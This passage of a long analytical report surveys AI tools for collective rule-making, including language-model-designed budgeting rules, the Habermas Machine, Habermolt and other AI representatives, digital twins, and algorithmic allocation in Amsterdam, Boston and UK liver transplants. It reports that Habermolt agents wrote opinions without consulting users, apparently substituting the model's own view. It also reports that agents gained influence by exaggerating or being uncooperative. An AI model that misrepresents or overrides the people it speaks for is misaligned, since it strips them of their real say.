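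Imitation players copy how people behaved under old rules, but a new rule may change behaviour in ways the old records cannot predict. Tacchetti and colleagues compare such changes to the spread of the telephone, which jumped once enough people had one. Training in small steps may help. They describe a method called HCMD-zero, which starts by dividing the fund at random, collects votes from real players, retrains the network and repeats. After about seven cycles, it produced a rule that was more popular than strong rules designed by people. Researchers using this method also don't need to think of rival rules, though they still control the game.

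Another difficulty is that residents may act strategically if they know their behaviour will train the next rule. For example, a landlords' association could ask its members to vote against every rule that taxed rent, even rules they would find acceptable. The players in these experiments had little reason to try anything similar, since they were strangers playing for a few pounds.

Tacchetti and colleagues also ask who gets to vote. Democratic AI used participants from online work platforms and simple majority rule. They recommend choosing participants more carefully, perhaps by lottery, and developing better voting rules. They accept that training an AI on votes or numerical scores gives people only a limited form of democracy, without deliberation, institutions or representative leaders. AI that helps people discuss rules in ordinary language might reduce this problem.

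The AI Economist shows why leaving out politics matters. According to the review, tax rates in the original study exceeded 50 per cent at every income level and reached 80 per cent for people on lower incomes. Tacchetti and colleagues doubt that such a policy would be politically acceptable. Voters would probably have rejected it, however well it scored in the simulation.

Koster and colleagues said in 2022 that they did not support "AI government" and saw Democratic AI as a way to develop policies that elected representatives could then adopt or reject. However, people could not try two real tax systems for ten rounds each before choosing one. Some effects of a tax, such as those on education or saving, would take decades to appear.

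### Rules written by language models

More recent projects use language models to write rules as computer code, which people can at least read. *Large Language Models for Designing Participatory Budgeting Rules* (Thach, Sha and Chan, 2026) applies this to participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend public money. Suppose a town has £100,000 to spend. Sixty per cent of residents want a park and a clinic, which cost £50,000 each, and the other 40 per cent want a £40,000 bus shelter. Funding the park and the clinic satisfies the most requests, but the minority gets nothing. A proportional rule would fund the shelter and either the park or the clinic, because the minority's 40 per cent share of the budget is enough to pay for the shelter.

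Thach and colleagues had a language model write many such rules, kept the highest-scoring ones and asked it to improve them. The score combined total satisfaction with a penalty for treating groups unfairly. They tested the rules on more than 600 real budgets from North America and Europe. The new rules generally satisfied more requests than existing proportional rules and were similarly fair. However, residents had voted on projects, not on the rules, and the researchers set the penalty for unfairness.

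*Healthcare Mechanisms from Policy-as-Code Search under Strategic Provider Response* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) did something similar for payments and bonuses in a simulated hospital. When the search's goal was profit, it found rules that increased up-coding, which means recording patients as sicker than they are to charge more. With a mixed goal and penalties for unsafe behaviour, it found rules that eliminated up-coding and halved the number of patients turned away, while keeping most of the money. Part of this improvement may not carry over to real hospitals, because the search could also adjust some settings that determined how the simulated staff behaved.

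The simulation also showed that a rule can reduce one problem while making another worse. Stricter audits reduced up-coding, but the hospital then more than doubled its preference for easy patients. Voters who saw only the up-coding figures would have thought the audits had worked.

A language model can also produce several good rules for the same problem. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes three ways of using a language model to design rules that discourage the manipulation of university grades. They led to a scheme for student enrolment, a system of payments for instructors and a set of rules without money. In *Discovering Adaptive Transmission Programs for Collective Innovation* (2026), five separate searches for ways to share information in simulated groups found five quite different solutions, which beat the best existing one by an average of 33 per cent.

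This variety could make voting more worthwhile by giving people real alternatives. A town could ask a language model for several budgeting rules, run each one on last year's ballots and show residents which projects it would have funded. Residents should also be able to change the penalty for unfairness and ask for new rules. Otherwise, every rule on the ballot would reflect the same view of how much weight to give projects that only a minority wants.

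## Can AI speak for large numbers of people when rules are made?

A town that asks a language model for new budgeting rules still needs residents to say what is wrong with the old ones and agree on something better. Twelve people can do this by talking, and researchers have built two kinds of AI tool to help a town of 20,000 do it. An AI mediator combines participants' contributions, for example by drafting a statement that most of them could accept. An AI representative takes part in place of someone who is absent. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) points out that a mediator can read thousands of opinions, but people still have to write them, read the drafts and come back as the discussion moves on. A representative saves people that time, but they may not know what it has said on their behalf.

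### Drafting a statement for a group

The best-tested AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, which a Google DeepMind team described in 2024. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who wrote about public debate.

Each member of a small group first writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts several group statements. A second model uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the drafts. Software counts the predicted rankings as votes and sends the top drafts to the group. The members rank these drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner. The system uses the criticisms to write new drafts, which the members also rank. Finally, they choose between the first winner and the revised one. Each question takes about 15 minutes.

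The software counts the predicted ballots by the Schulze method, which compares drafts in pairs. With three drafts, if the majorities form a cycle like the one on Nour, Owen and Pat's committee, the method in effect disregards the narrowest majority. Suppose the model predicts these rankings for seven residents:

| Residents | First | Second | Third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
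| 2 | C | A | B |

Draft A beats B by 5 to 2, B beats C by 5 to 2, and C beats A by 4 to 3. The method disregards the narrowest result, C's win over A, so A wins. But suppose the model's prediction is wrong for one of the first three residents, who would really rank B first, then C, then A. A now beats B by only 4 to 3, so the method disregards that result instead and B wins. In the experiments, people ranked the drafts themselves before one went forward, so a wrong prediction could keep a good draft off the ballot but could not decide the vote.

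Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators. The machine produced its statements in seconds, while the mediators took minutes. Participants liked the revised statements better than the first ones, and groups were less divided afterwards. The first statements weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, and the revised ones gave minorities somewhat more weight. The results were similar in a demographically representative sample of the UK. The team's tests found that the simulated election contributed more than any other part of the system.

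This is good evidence that software can help strangers find common ground. But the groups had no more than five members, and their agreements had no practical effect. People may behave differently when the statement they are agreeing to could raise their taxes.

In a 2026 assessment of their own system, the developers treat its statements as proposals for people to criticise, approve or reject, and do not want it to make binding policy. They worry that a statement designed to win wide approval among thousands of people may be short and bland. It is also hard to check whether a statement drawn from 1,000 opinions reflects them or includes opinions the model made up. The model's predictions may be worse for people who write in non-standard English, and someone who learned how the system worked could misstate their opinion to influence the draft.

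The developers suggest handling large groups in layers. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would write a statement of common ground for each table, then for each cluster of ten tables, then for all ten clusters together. People could inspect the statements at every layer, which is an advantage, but the seating plan could strongly affect the result. If every layer simply followed its majority, 216 residents could decide the outcome by holding six seats at each of six tables in each of six clusters, while 400 residents seated four to a table would lose at every table. The Habermas Machine reduces this risk by giving minorities more weight than simple majority rule does. It would still be sensible to assign seats at random so that nobody could arrange the tables to favor one side.

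### Several statements instead of one

A single statement summarizes a group's views poorly when its members disagree. Fish, Gölz and colleagues developed generative social choice, in which a language model instead writes a short list of statements to represent everyone's opinions. The method has a mathematical guarantee of proportional representation.

Suppose 100 residents write freely about home care, and the list has five statements, each representing 20 people. Roughly, the guarantee means that no 20 residents would all rate the same unlisted statement at 4 out of 5 or higher while all rating their own assigned statements below 4. This must also be true for any other rating in place of 4.

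This guarantee is weaker than it sounds. If 20 night workers would all give a 4 to a statement asking for visits after 10 p.m., it ensures only that at least one of them gets a statement they would rate at least 4. If there are 30 night workers, at least 11 do. If there are 15, the guarantee does not apply, because they are too few to be entitled to one of the five places. The proof also assumes that the model can find the best statement for any group and predict people's ratings correctly. A model that did this badly would still produce five fluent statements, so the council might not notice.

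Even so, the list would be more useful to a council than one bland paragraph, because it would probably show that night workers have a distinct problem. It would not determine how many hours of care they should get.

### What governments do with these tools

Most governments that use AI in public participation use it for something simpler. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, examined 50 cases from 22 countries with the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026), sorts the tools into nine types. The most common ones analyse large numbers of comments, answer people's questions through a chatbot, or translate. Tools that help run live discussions are a separate type that governments are still experimenting with. Most of the projects are pilots or one-off efforts, and local governments have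 led the way.

Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Artificial intelligence can strengthen citizen participation* (2026) gives two examples from 2024. In Cambridge, UK, software helped officials analyse written responses to a public consultation in about half the time. In Finland, the innovation agency Sitra consulted more than 18,000 people using Polis, a platform on which people vote on each other's statements. Swindon's council, also in the UK, built a tool that rewrites technical documents in an easy-to-read format for people with learning disabilities. This modest use of AI may do more for participation than a more sophisticated one, because people need to be able to read a plan before they can object to it.

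*Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking*, a chapter of the OECD's report, uses cases found through desk research, and the OECD warns that the findings may not apply more widely. Projects that failed quietly are probably missing. The OECD also says that AI cannot repair the weak link between consultations and decisions. In its 2023 survey, fewer than one in three people thought their government would adopt an opinion expressed in a public consultation. Faster analysis of responses doesn't help if officials have already decided. The OECD recommends that governments involve citizens in developing and governing the AI tools themselves. That would be participation in design, but the most common uses it found help people give input or help officials process it.

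Summaries can also omit what matters most. Suppose 5,000 residents comment on home care. Most ask for more hours, but twelve say that the lift in their building is so unreliable that carers sometimes give up and leave. A summary that ranks topics by frequency would leave out the lifts, although the council could fix them more cheaply than it could pay for more hours. In *Democracy's Compression Problem* (Reboot Democracy, August 2026), Beth Noveck argues that every summary determines what an institution comes to know. She wants summaries to stay faithful to what people said, preserve disagreement, link back to the original comments, allow people to contest how they are represented, and lead to actual decisions. The links may be the easiest of these to provide, and they would let any of the twelve residents find out that their comment had not been counted.

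### Standing in for someone who is absent

To test whether an AI representative is faithful, people first need to define faithfulness. According to Low and colleagues, Jarrett and colleagues (2025) call a representative faithful if the group reaches the same outcome as it would have if the person had taken part. Jarrett and colleagues also trained language models to stand in for people seeking consensus, and found that the models could come close to this standard.

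The definition is practical because it ignores differences that don't change the outcome, but whether it protects people depends on how many of them agents replace at once. Suppose 100 residents would vote 60 to 40 for a guaranteed minimum of care. If an agent replaces one supporter and votes the wrong way, the minimum still passes by 59 to 41, so the agent counts as faithful. Each of the 100 agents might pass this test separately, but if all 100 replace their owners together and 15 of the supporters' agents make the same mistake, the minimum fails by 45 to 55. Random mistakes would partly cancel out, but agents that run on the same model are likely to share some mistakes, which don't cancel out.

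The definition also covers only the outcome, so an agent that votes correctly but says nothing useful would count as faithful. A person who loses a vote may still have made an argument that others remember the next time, as members of the Minnesota coalition did over several years.

### Habermolt

Low and colleagues built Habermolt, a public website where AI agents deliberate for their users, to see how this works in practice. By May 2026, its 159 agents had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 discussions.

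A new user's agent interviews them and writes what it learns into a memory, a plain text document that it uses in every discussion. The agent checks for open discussions as often as the user has chosen and joins those for which it judges its memory to be good enough. It then writes a short opinion on the user's behalf without asking them. A user who cares about a topic can instead send the agent to a particular discussion, and the agent interviews them about it first.

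The agents then look for a statement the group can accept. Any agent can propose one if an important position seems to be missing. Every agent ranks all the proposals, and the Schulze method determines the winner. There are no rounds, so a new proposal can arrive weeks after an agent made its ranking. The software puts the new proposal in the middle of each existing ranking, and agents can move it up or down the next time they are active.

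Users can edit the memory, opinions, rankings and proposals at any time, and the software immediately recalculates the result. Each week, they get an email about the action by their agent that seems most likely to misrepresent them. Another AI model picks this action based on the agent's memory, so the check could catch an agent that strays from its memory, but not a mistake in the memory itself.

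Low and colleagues compared how similar the opinions in each discussion were, on a scale where texts with the same meaning score close to 1.

| How the agent produced the opinion | Average similarity | Opinions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From memory, by one of the site's agents | 0.745 | 766 |
| By an agent that the user ran elsewhere | 0.747 | 107 |
| After an interview on the topic | 0.649 | 33 |

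Opinions that agents wrote without consulting their users were more alike. In the most extreme case, 36 of 54 opinions in one discussion began with the same four words, "Technical safety governance is". Almost all of those agents had substantial memories to draw on. Agents with longer memories did not write more distinctive opinions, and if anything, their opinions were slightly more alike.

Only 33 opinions came from interviews on the topic, and the users who chose to discuss it may hold more unusual views than those who leave everything to their agents. Similar opinions can also be accurate, because 50 people who agree should have 50 similar opinions. Low and colleagues did not ask users what they thought about each topic and compare their answers with what their agents wrote, so the data cannot show how often the agents were wrong. Still, it is hard to believe that 36 people would have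 begun in the same way. Most likely, the model's own view of the topic was replacing the information it had about its users. The figures show that this problem exists, but not how common it would be in a town.

Of the 91 people who had submitted an opinion through one of the site's own agents, only eight had ever revised one. The others may have been satisfied, or not interested enough to check, since nothing depended on the result. At 412 Food Rescue, 13 participants retrained their models, but researchers met with them in several sessions as part of a study. Letting people correct an agent does not seem to help much unless something prompts them to do it.

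Even when a user corrects an agent, the correction usually affects only what the agent does next. If an agent has wrongly said in 20 discussions that its owner opposes a tax, the owner has to find and fix each statement. The site also has no way to distinguish the correction of a mistake from a change of mind. Low and colleagues point out that the problem gets worse as an agent does more for its owner. They suggest dividing the agent's memory into separate items, so that users could see which contributions each item had shaped.

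They also compared ten ways of producing a group statement. The site's own method was best at writing statements that agents recognised as their own, while a single model instructed to be specific wrote the statements that a policymaker could most easily act on. This fits the worry about bland statements, but the evidence is weak because the comparison used only ten discussions and AI models did all the judging. One judge rated the specific statements as representing agents better than an ordinary summary in 26 per cent of the clear cases, and another did so in 87 per cent.

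### How well can software predict a person?

A digital twin is a model that uses data about a person to predict what they would say or choose. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, tested digital twins on data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. On a website, 267 volunteers had chosen between pairs of policies from the two main candidates' programmes. Gudiño-Rosero trained language models on the choices of half the volunteers, then used the models to predict the other half's choices.

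The best model was right 76.68 per cent of the time and most of the others about 70 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The models usually did better than assuming that everyone on the left prefers Lula's policies and everyone on the right prefers Bolsonaro's. They could also predict choices between two policies of the same candidate, which party loyalty can't explain. But all of them were more accurate for liberals than for conservatives and centrists, and for people with a college education than for people without one. An election that used such twins would therefore represent some groups' views more accurately than others'.

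This part of the work first appeared in 2024, and today's models would probably do better. But even a better model would be limited by the information in this test, where the twins were given only facts such as a person's age, sex, education, location and political leaning. Two people with the same profile would get the same predictions, even if one had lost her job and the other had just opened a pharmacy. If each twin had interviewed its owner, its predictions could reflect that difference.

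The same models were more useful for estimating what the whole group wanted. The choices of a random 5 per cent of the 267 volunteers explained only about 30 per cent of the variation in how popular each policy was with the whole group. Adding a model's predictions of some of the others' choices raised this to about 75 per cent. A town could use this method to get more from a small survey, but the people whose choices the model predicted would not have taken part.

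Gudiño-Rosero also built twins of six Swiss political parties from the speeches and votes of 138 members of parliament. An agent stood in for each member, and a mediator wrote statements on 12 proposals that later went to a popular vote. The software then checked how many of a party's internal factions each statement represented. After five rounds, the statements usually represented more factions than the party's own press release did (on 10 of 12 proposals for the Social Democrats and 7 of 11 for the right-wing Swiss People's Party). But the same agents gave the mediator feedback and judged the results, which gave its statements an advantage over the press releases, and no member of parliament evaluated the statements. The agents' ratings of the press releases matched ratings based on the members' later speeches fairly well for the Social Democrats (a correlation of 0.68) but poorly for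 the People's Party (0.22).

### Agents in a policy discussion

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 746 Americans tried three ways of dividing an AI safety budget among four aims. On privacy, for example, the aims included limiting government surveillance and requiring consent to use personal data.

| Process | What the participant did | Satisfaction out of 10 |
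| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct discussion | Discussed the budget with four AI agents | 7.6 |
| Personal representative | Gave an interview, then an agent joined the discussion | 6.9 |
| Single AI | Gave an interview, then one model wrote the budget | 6.1 |

People preferred a representative to a single AI, and preferred speaking for themselves to both. Anthis and colleagues calculate that representatives closed 68 per cent of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82 per cent of the gap in perceived fairness. The satisfaction figure depends on the measure, and is only about half in the table's ratings, which people gave after trying all three.

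Most participants agreed that their agent had represented them accurately, though one wrote, "I felt like my agent was steamrolled". Others, when speaking for themselves, found it hard to keep up with AI agents. No process included a discussion among several humans, so the study cannot show whether people would rather send an agent than meet their neighbours. When the researchers asked about this, opinions were evenly split.

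Direct discussion also changed people's minds more. On average, people moved 15.4 percentage points of their preferred budget after speaking for themselves and 13.9 points after an agent spoke for them, a small but statistically significant difference. This suggests that people learn a little less when they send an agent, though the study did not test whether the changes were improvements.

Anthis and colleagues also ran almost 6,000 discussions with simulated people to find out what gives an agent influence. They measured how close the final budget was to what each simulated person wanted. If *p* is the person's preferred share for each aim and *g* is the group's, the similarity is

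100 − ½(|*p*₁ − *g*₁| + |*p*₂ − *g*₂| + |*p*₃ − *g*₃| + |*p*₄ − *g*₄|)

For example, someone who wants to split the budget 40, 30, 20 and 10 but gets an equal split of 25 each scores 100 − ½(15 + 5 + 5 + 15) = 80.

Agents had more influence when they were told to write longer messages or be less cooperative, and when they spoke later. Stating the person's preferred numbers honestly also helped. Exaggerating them helped less, but was still better than giving no numbers. Agents that ran on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than the others, and those that ran on Mistral Large had less. A similar gap between models appeared when Anthropic's employees let agents trade for them, and the employees with the weaker model did not seem to notice.

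These are serious problems for a system that promises everyone an equal say. A resident who knows that long messages work could gain more influence than a neighbour who does not. If everyone wrote long messages, nobody would gain an advantage and the discussions would become very long. Anthis and colleagues suggest limiting how often each agent can speak. The organisers could also give everyone the same model, but that would make it more likely that all 36 opinions open the same way.

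Agents may also agree too easily. Anthis and colleagues first had agents write policies in ordinary language. In 1,000 discussions with simulated people, the agents agreed so readily that every discussion ended at the first opportunity. The researchers then switched to budgets, because giving more to one aim means giving less to another. Almost everyone can agree to "a fair and sustainable care system", so a town that used such agents might likewise want to ask how much of an existing service people would give up for a new one.

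Anthis and colleagues suggest that agents could discuss policies using confidential information that companies and governments cannot share with the public. People could then influence decisions they are now excluded from because the information is secret. This use deserves particular caution because an agent's owner, unable to see the information, could not judge whether the agent had used it well.

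### Telling an agent too little

Even a good agent can represent its owner badly if the owner doesn't tell it enough. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, model two people who each decide how much to tell their agent. The agent starts with a guess about what people in general want. On average, it reports

λ × the person's real preference + (1 − λ) × the initial guess

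where λ rises from 0 to 1 as the person explains more. The group's decision is the average of the two reports.

Suppose Alice and Bob are choosing how strongly a charity should favour poor areas, on a scale from 0 to 10. Their agents start with a guess of 5, and Alice and Bob each explain enough to make λ equal to 0.5. If Alice wants 9 and Bob wants 1, the agents report 7 and 3. The result is 5, as it would be if Alice and Bob had spoken for themselves. But if Alice wants 9 and Bob wants 7, the agents report 7 and 6. The result is 6.5, although Alice and Bob would have settled on 8 without the agents.

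People who lean the same way therefore lose some of their influence to the agents' initial guess. Chen and colleagues show that they also have a reason to explain less, because each can rely on the other to explain. People who disagree explain more, to stop the other from pulling the result away from what they want. Nobody explains everything in either case, partly because Chen and colleagues assume that doing so would take infinite effort. Agents can still be worth using when participating in person takes a lot of time.

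The model covers withholding information but not lying, which averaging the reports would reward. If Alice wants 7 and Bob wants 1, full and honest reports give 4. If Alice says 10 instead, the result is 5.5, which is closer to what she wants. An agent that trusted its owner would pass the exaggeration on. Using the median instead of the average would discourage this in a larger group, but somebody would have to change the rules.

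### Votes that investors never cast

Shareholder votes might be a good place to try AI representatives, because so few small investors take part now. People who own shares through a fund usually leave the voting to its managers. When the fund company Vanguard ran a pilot that let investors choose a voting policy, only 2 per cent of those eligible opted in. In *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025) propose giving every investor an AI model that learns their views and votes for them. Investors would be told how their representative had voted and why, and could correct it.

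The proposal has not had a trial, but its formula shows how much a technical choice can matter. The model estimates the probability that each investor would support a resolution, and the fund weights these estimates by how much each person has invested:

| Investor | Share of the fund | Estimated probability of support | Contribution to the total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 70% | 0.4 | 28% |
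| Ben | 20% | 0.9 | 18% |
| Cleo | 10% | 0.9 | 9% |

Total support is 55 per cent, so a fund that follows the majority votes in favour. The proposal also allows the fund to round each estimate to a yes or a no first. If it does, Ana's 0.4 becomes a no, support falls to 30 per cent, and the fund votes against. The three investors' views are the same in both cases, and they may not know that the fund could choose whether to round.

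Fulay, Demir and colleagues also hope that a representative could eventually vote the way its owner would after studying the issue. This could lead to better decisions, since few people have time to read hundreds of resolutions a year. It would also make mistakes harder to detect. If Cleo objected to a vote, the company running the system could always reply that she would agree if she knew more. A safer version would show her the information that changed the prediction and let her decide whether it changes her mind.

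### Input or design?

An AI mediator can let more people take part in design if they use it to work on the rules. The council could ask residents whether home care should include a guaranteed minimum, let the Habermas Machine draft proposals from their answers, and commit beforehand to a binding vote on the winning proposal. Residents would also need the right to propose questions, because otherwise the council could avoid the awkward ones. This process would reach people who cannot spend four hours at a meeting every other Monday. If the council used the same software only to summarise comments on a plan it had already written, residents would be giving input rather than helping to design the rules, even if the summary was accurate.

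It is harder for an AI representative to give people a real part in design. A person needs to understand a decision well enough to know what they want from it, and someone who first hears about it in a weekly email hasn't had time to do that. Their agent may have predicted their vote correctly, but it has only passed on input from an earlier interview. If the agent shows its owner a draft, explains what is at stake and waits for an answer before the vote counts, the owner has taken part. Nobody could review every decision this way, so it would make sense to let agents handle routine questions alone and require their owners' approval for changes to the rules.

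Agents could also hide how few people are involved. When only 2 per cent of investors opt in, anyone can see that the other 98 per cent had no part in the result. If agents voted on everyone's behalf, turnout would appear to be 100 per cent. A town that allowed agents to vote could publish two totals, one for votes that residents cast or approved themselves and one for votes that agents cast alone. It could then change a rule only if the change won in both.

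## What happened when public bodies automated allocation?

Public bodies were using software to make allocation decisions long before anyone proposed that AI agents vote on people's behalf. Four cases, none involving a language model, are documented well enough to trace from objective to outcome: welfare checks in Amsterdam, school start times in Boston, liver transplants in the UK and welfare debts in Australia. Amsterdam trained a fairly simple machine-learning model, Boston used optimisation software and the UK used a statistical formula. Australia's simple automation did little more than spread a year's income evenly over the year.

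### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker decides whether to pass the application to the city's investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants and visit homes unannounced. Payments may be late in the meantime. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint report by three news organisations, says that more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019, the city began to design Smart Check, software that would choose which applicants to investigate but would not allocate the benefits themselves.

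Officials in the welfare department set the objective, which was to investigate fewer people, find more errors among those they did investigate, and avoid bias. They hoped to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection. The model learned from 3,400 past investigations and gave each applicant a risk score based on 15 facts, such as their assets and the number of addresses on file.

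The city also had to decide what counted as bias. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives figures for the first version of the model, which look quite different depending on the question:

| Question | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What share did the model flag? | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| What share did it flag wrongly? | 13.7% | 17.7% |
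| Of people with nothing wrong, what share did it flag? | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Of people it flagged, what share had nothing wrong? | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the fourth. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

When groups make errors at different rates, a model that gives them equal results on one measure usually gives them unequal results on another. Suppose 200 of 1,000 applicants in one group have made serious errors, and 100 of 1,000 in another. If the model catches 70 per cent of these applicants in each group and wrongly flags 60 others in each, it passes the city's test. But 60 of the 200 people it flags in the first group (30 per cent) have made no serious error, compared with 60 of 130 in the second (46 per cent).

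To correct the bias, the city retrained the model, giving less weight to past cases in which people with non-Western nationalities had made serious errors and more weight to similar cases involving people with Western nationalities. In tests, the gap between the two groups almost disappeared, but the gap between parents and other applicants grew.

The city consulted data protection officials and the consulting firm Deloitte, who approved the plan. It also consulted the Participation Council, a body of up to 15 welfare recipients, advocates and other representatives. The council first heard about the plan in late 2021, two years after work had begun, and advised the city to stop in March 2022. According to the city's account on Openresearch Amsterdam, the council considered it discriminatory to treat age as a risk factor, and thought it disproportionate to process so much personal data to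 find a small number of irregularities. The city removed age and some other variables, then continued with the plan. Elected councillors learned about the pilot only in the month it was due to begin.

The pilot ran in 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 real applications. The journalists found that the model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at picking the right ones. The bias had also reversed, with women now 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. The model probably flagged more people because its cutoff was too low. More than half of the past cases in its training data had deserved an investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people. Lighthouse Reports found the reversed bias harder to explain.

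The city describes the pilot more favorably, saying that it appeared to work better than the old method, with fewer false alarms, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The journalists' account deserves more weight because they published their code and data. But they also point out that the model replaced the caseworkers' first check during the pilot, so the city could not compare the two directly.

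The Participation Council had no power to stop the pilot. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended it in November 2023, although the team had wanted another year. The city council agreed with his decision the following April, by which time the project had cost roughly €535,000. Caseworkers took over again, although the city's own tests had found that they too were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

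In January 2024, Amsterdam's city government abolished the Participation Council. The decision (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024) cites an evaluation that found the system was not working properly, and does not mention Smart Check. A new advisory council followed a year later. Under the *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025), the city appoints its members, and former members of either council cannot join. The stated reason is to give other people a turn, but the rule also excludes everyone who advised on Smart Check.

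Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, asked why it did not build software to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. This would be much like looking for Mill Street, the food pantry that was too busy to send a request. Bias testing would not have led the team to this idea, because the tests did not examine the software's objective.

### Boston's school start times

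A school bus can serve several schools only if they start at different times. If one bus serves a high school at 7:30, an elementary school at 8:30 and another at 9:30, the high school can't move to 8:30 unless an elementary school takes the 7:30 slot or the district pays for another bus. Boston Public Schools wanted teenagers to start later because research suggests they learn better with more sleep. It also wanted to control transport costs and send fewer young children home after 4 p.m.

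A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built software to search for a timetable for the whole district. The criteria came from community feedback, according to INFORMS's *Optimized school bus routing helps school districts design better policies*, so families had some influence on the objective. The district held 17 meetings during 18 months of outreach and reached about 10,000 students, relatives and staff. But The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019) points out that the district never properly explained how the plan would change students' schedules, or let families try out the model.

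The planned schedule did what the district had asked for. WHDH, a local television station, reported that more high schools would start after 8 a.m. and more elementary pupils would finish before 4 p.m. Families saw the new times in December 2017. Nearly 85 per cent of the district had a new start time, and hundreds of families faced a move from 9:30 to 7:15, according to a Boston Globe article quoted in Slashdot's *MIT's Elegant Schoolbus Algorithm Was No Match For Angry Parents*. Some parents would have had to change their working hours or leave their jobs. GBH (2017) reported that parents also told the district they would have to pay for more after-school care if schools finished earlier.

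Nearly 9,000 people signed a petition against the plan. The district replied that its equity analysis had found no link between the changes and race or income, according to *5 questions about Boston's plan to change school start times, answered* (2017). Even if the changes themselves had no such link, an earlier finish is harder on a parent who can't afford childcare than on one who can. The local branch of the NAACP and other civil rights groups called the decision "not racially equitable" in a statement reproduced by QUEST, a parents' group. The district had the same problem as the home-care council with its questionnaires, because an hour's change is easy to measure but matters much more to some people than to others.

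The school district could change the plan as easily as it had adopted it. On 22 December, the superintendent, Tommy Chang, withdrew it, nine months before the new times would have taken effect. He said the old times, which stayed in force, still contained "institutional inequities". In September 2018, the MIT team supplied data for an interactive Boston Globe article that let readers explore the trade-offs. A similar tool could have helped families at the 17 meetings.

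### The UK's liver score

In March 2018, the UK began to offer most livers from donors who had died of brain death through a national scheme. Software estimates how long each adult on the routine waiting list would live with a given liver and without a transplant. The difference is the patient's Transplant Benefit Score, and the patient with the highest score gets the first offer. The estimates use 28 facts about the donor and the patient. (Some patients, including the most urgent cases, get livers by other routes.)

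NHS Blood and Transplant, a public body, developed its liver allocation scheme with a group of specialists and discussed the principles at annual meetings with patient groups. The aim was to give each liver to the patient who would gain the most life from it. However, the developers had good data for only the first five years after a transplant, so they counted only the life gained in that period.

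Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, explain why this matters. Most patients can expect to live for about 4.5 of the first five years after a transplant, so the score depends mostly on how long they would live without one. Younger patients tend to survive longer while they wait. In this invented example, the cap reverses the order of two patients:

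| Expected years of life | Without a transplant | With a transplant | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patient aged 30, counting five years | 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Patient aged 60, counting five years | 1.5 | 4.5 | 3 |
| Patient aged 30, counting a whole life | 4 | 34 | 30 |
| Patient aged 60, counting a whole life | 2 | 14 | 12 |

The liver goes to the 60-year-old, although the 30-year-old would gain far more years. This result came from a gap in the data, a problem that a patient group had pointed out through official channels in 2015, three years before the launch. The result could be defended because the 60-year-old would die sooner without the liver, but that was not the scheme's intended objective.

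The evidence that younger patients lose out is fairly strong. TechInformed, citing NHS figures reported by the BBC, says they were waiting 156 days longer on average than patients over 60. In a modelling study by Attia and colleagues (2024), quoted in PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), older patients who were not ill enough to join the list had a higher predicted benefit than many younger patients with urgent disease. One liver specialist told the Financial Times that nobody under 45 could score high enough to get priority. NHS Blood and Transplant replied that 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score in three years, and another 285 by other routes. The reply refutes the specialist's claim but does not show that younger patients had a fair chance, because it does not include the number who were waiting.

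The formula also wrongly predicted that a patient with liver cancer would survive longer without a transplant than an otherwise identical patient without cancer. For the first three years, patients with cancer rarely received livers through the score. The developers had used separate data for the two groups, which may be why nobody noticed the error sooner.

The scheme has also done some good. Allen, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, found that fewer people died on the waiting list in its first two years, and that survival after transplants did not get worse. Later figures are less clear. Before the scheme, 10 to 11 per cent of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then, the figure has ranged from 6 to 12 per cent, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National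 Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*. The pandemic disrupted some of those years, and the move from regional to national sharing could have saved lives even without a score.

Patients had very little power over the score. Narayanan and colleagues retell the story of Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old who discovered by accident that the score existed. Doctors could not override it and she could not appeal. When she asked the health service to explain it, staff repeatedly told her that she would not understand. A surgeon and his team had built a web app that calculates the score for any patient, and she used it to work out how the score treated younger people.

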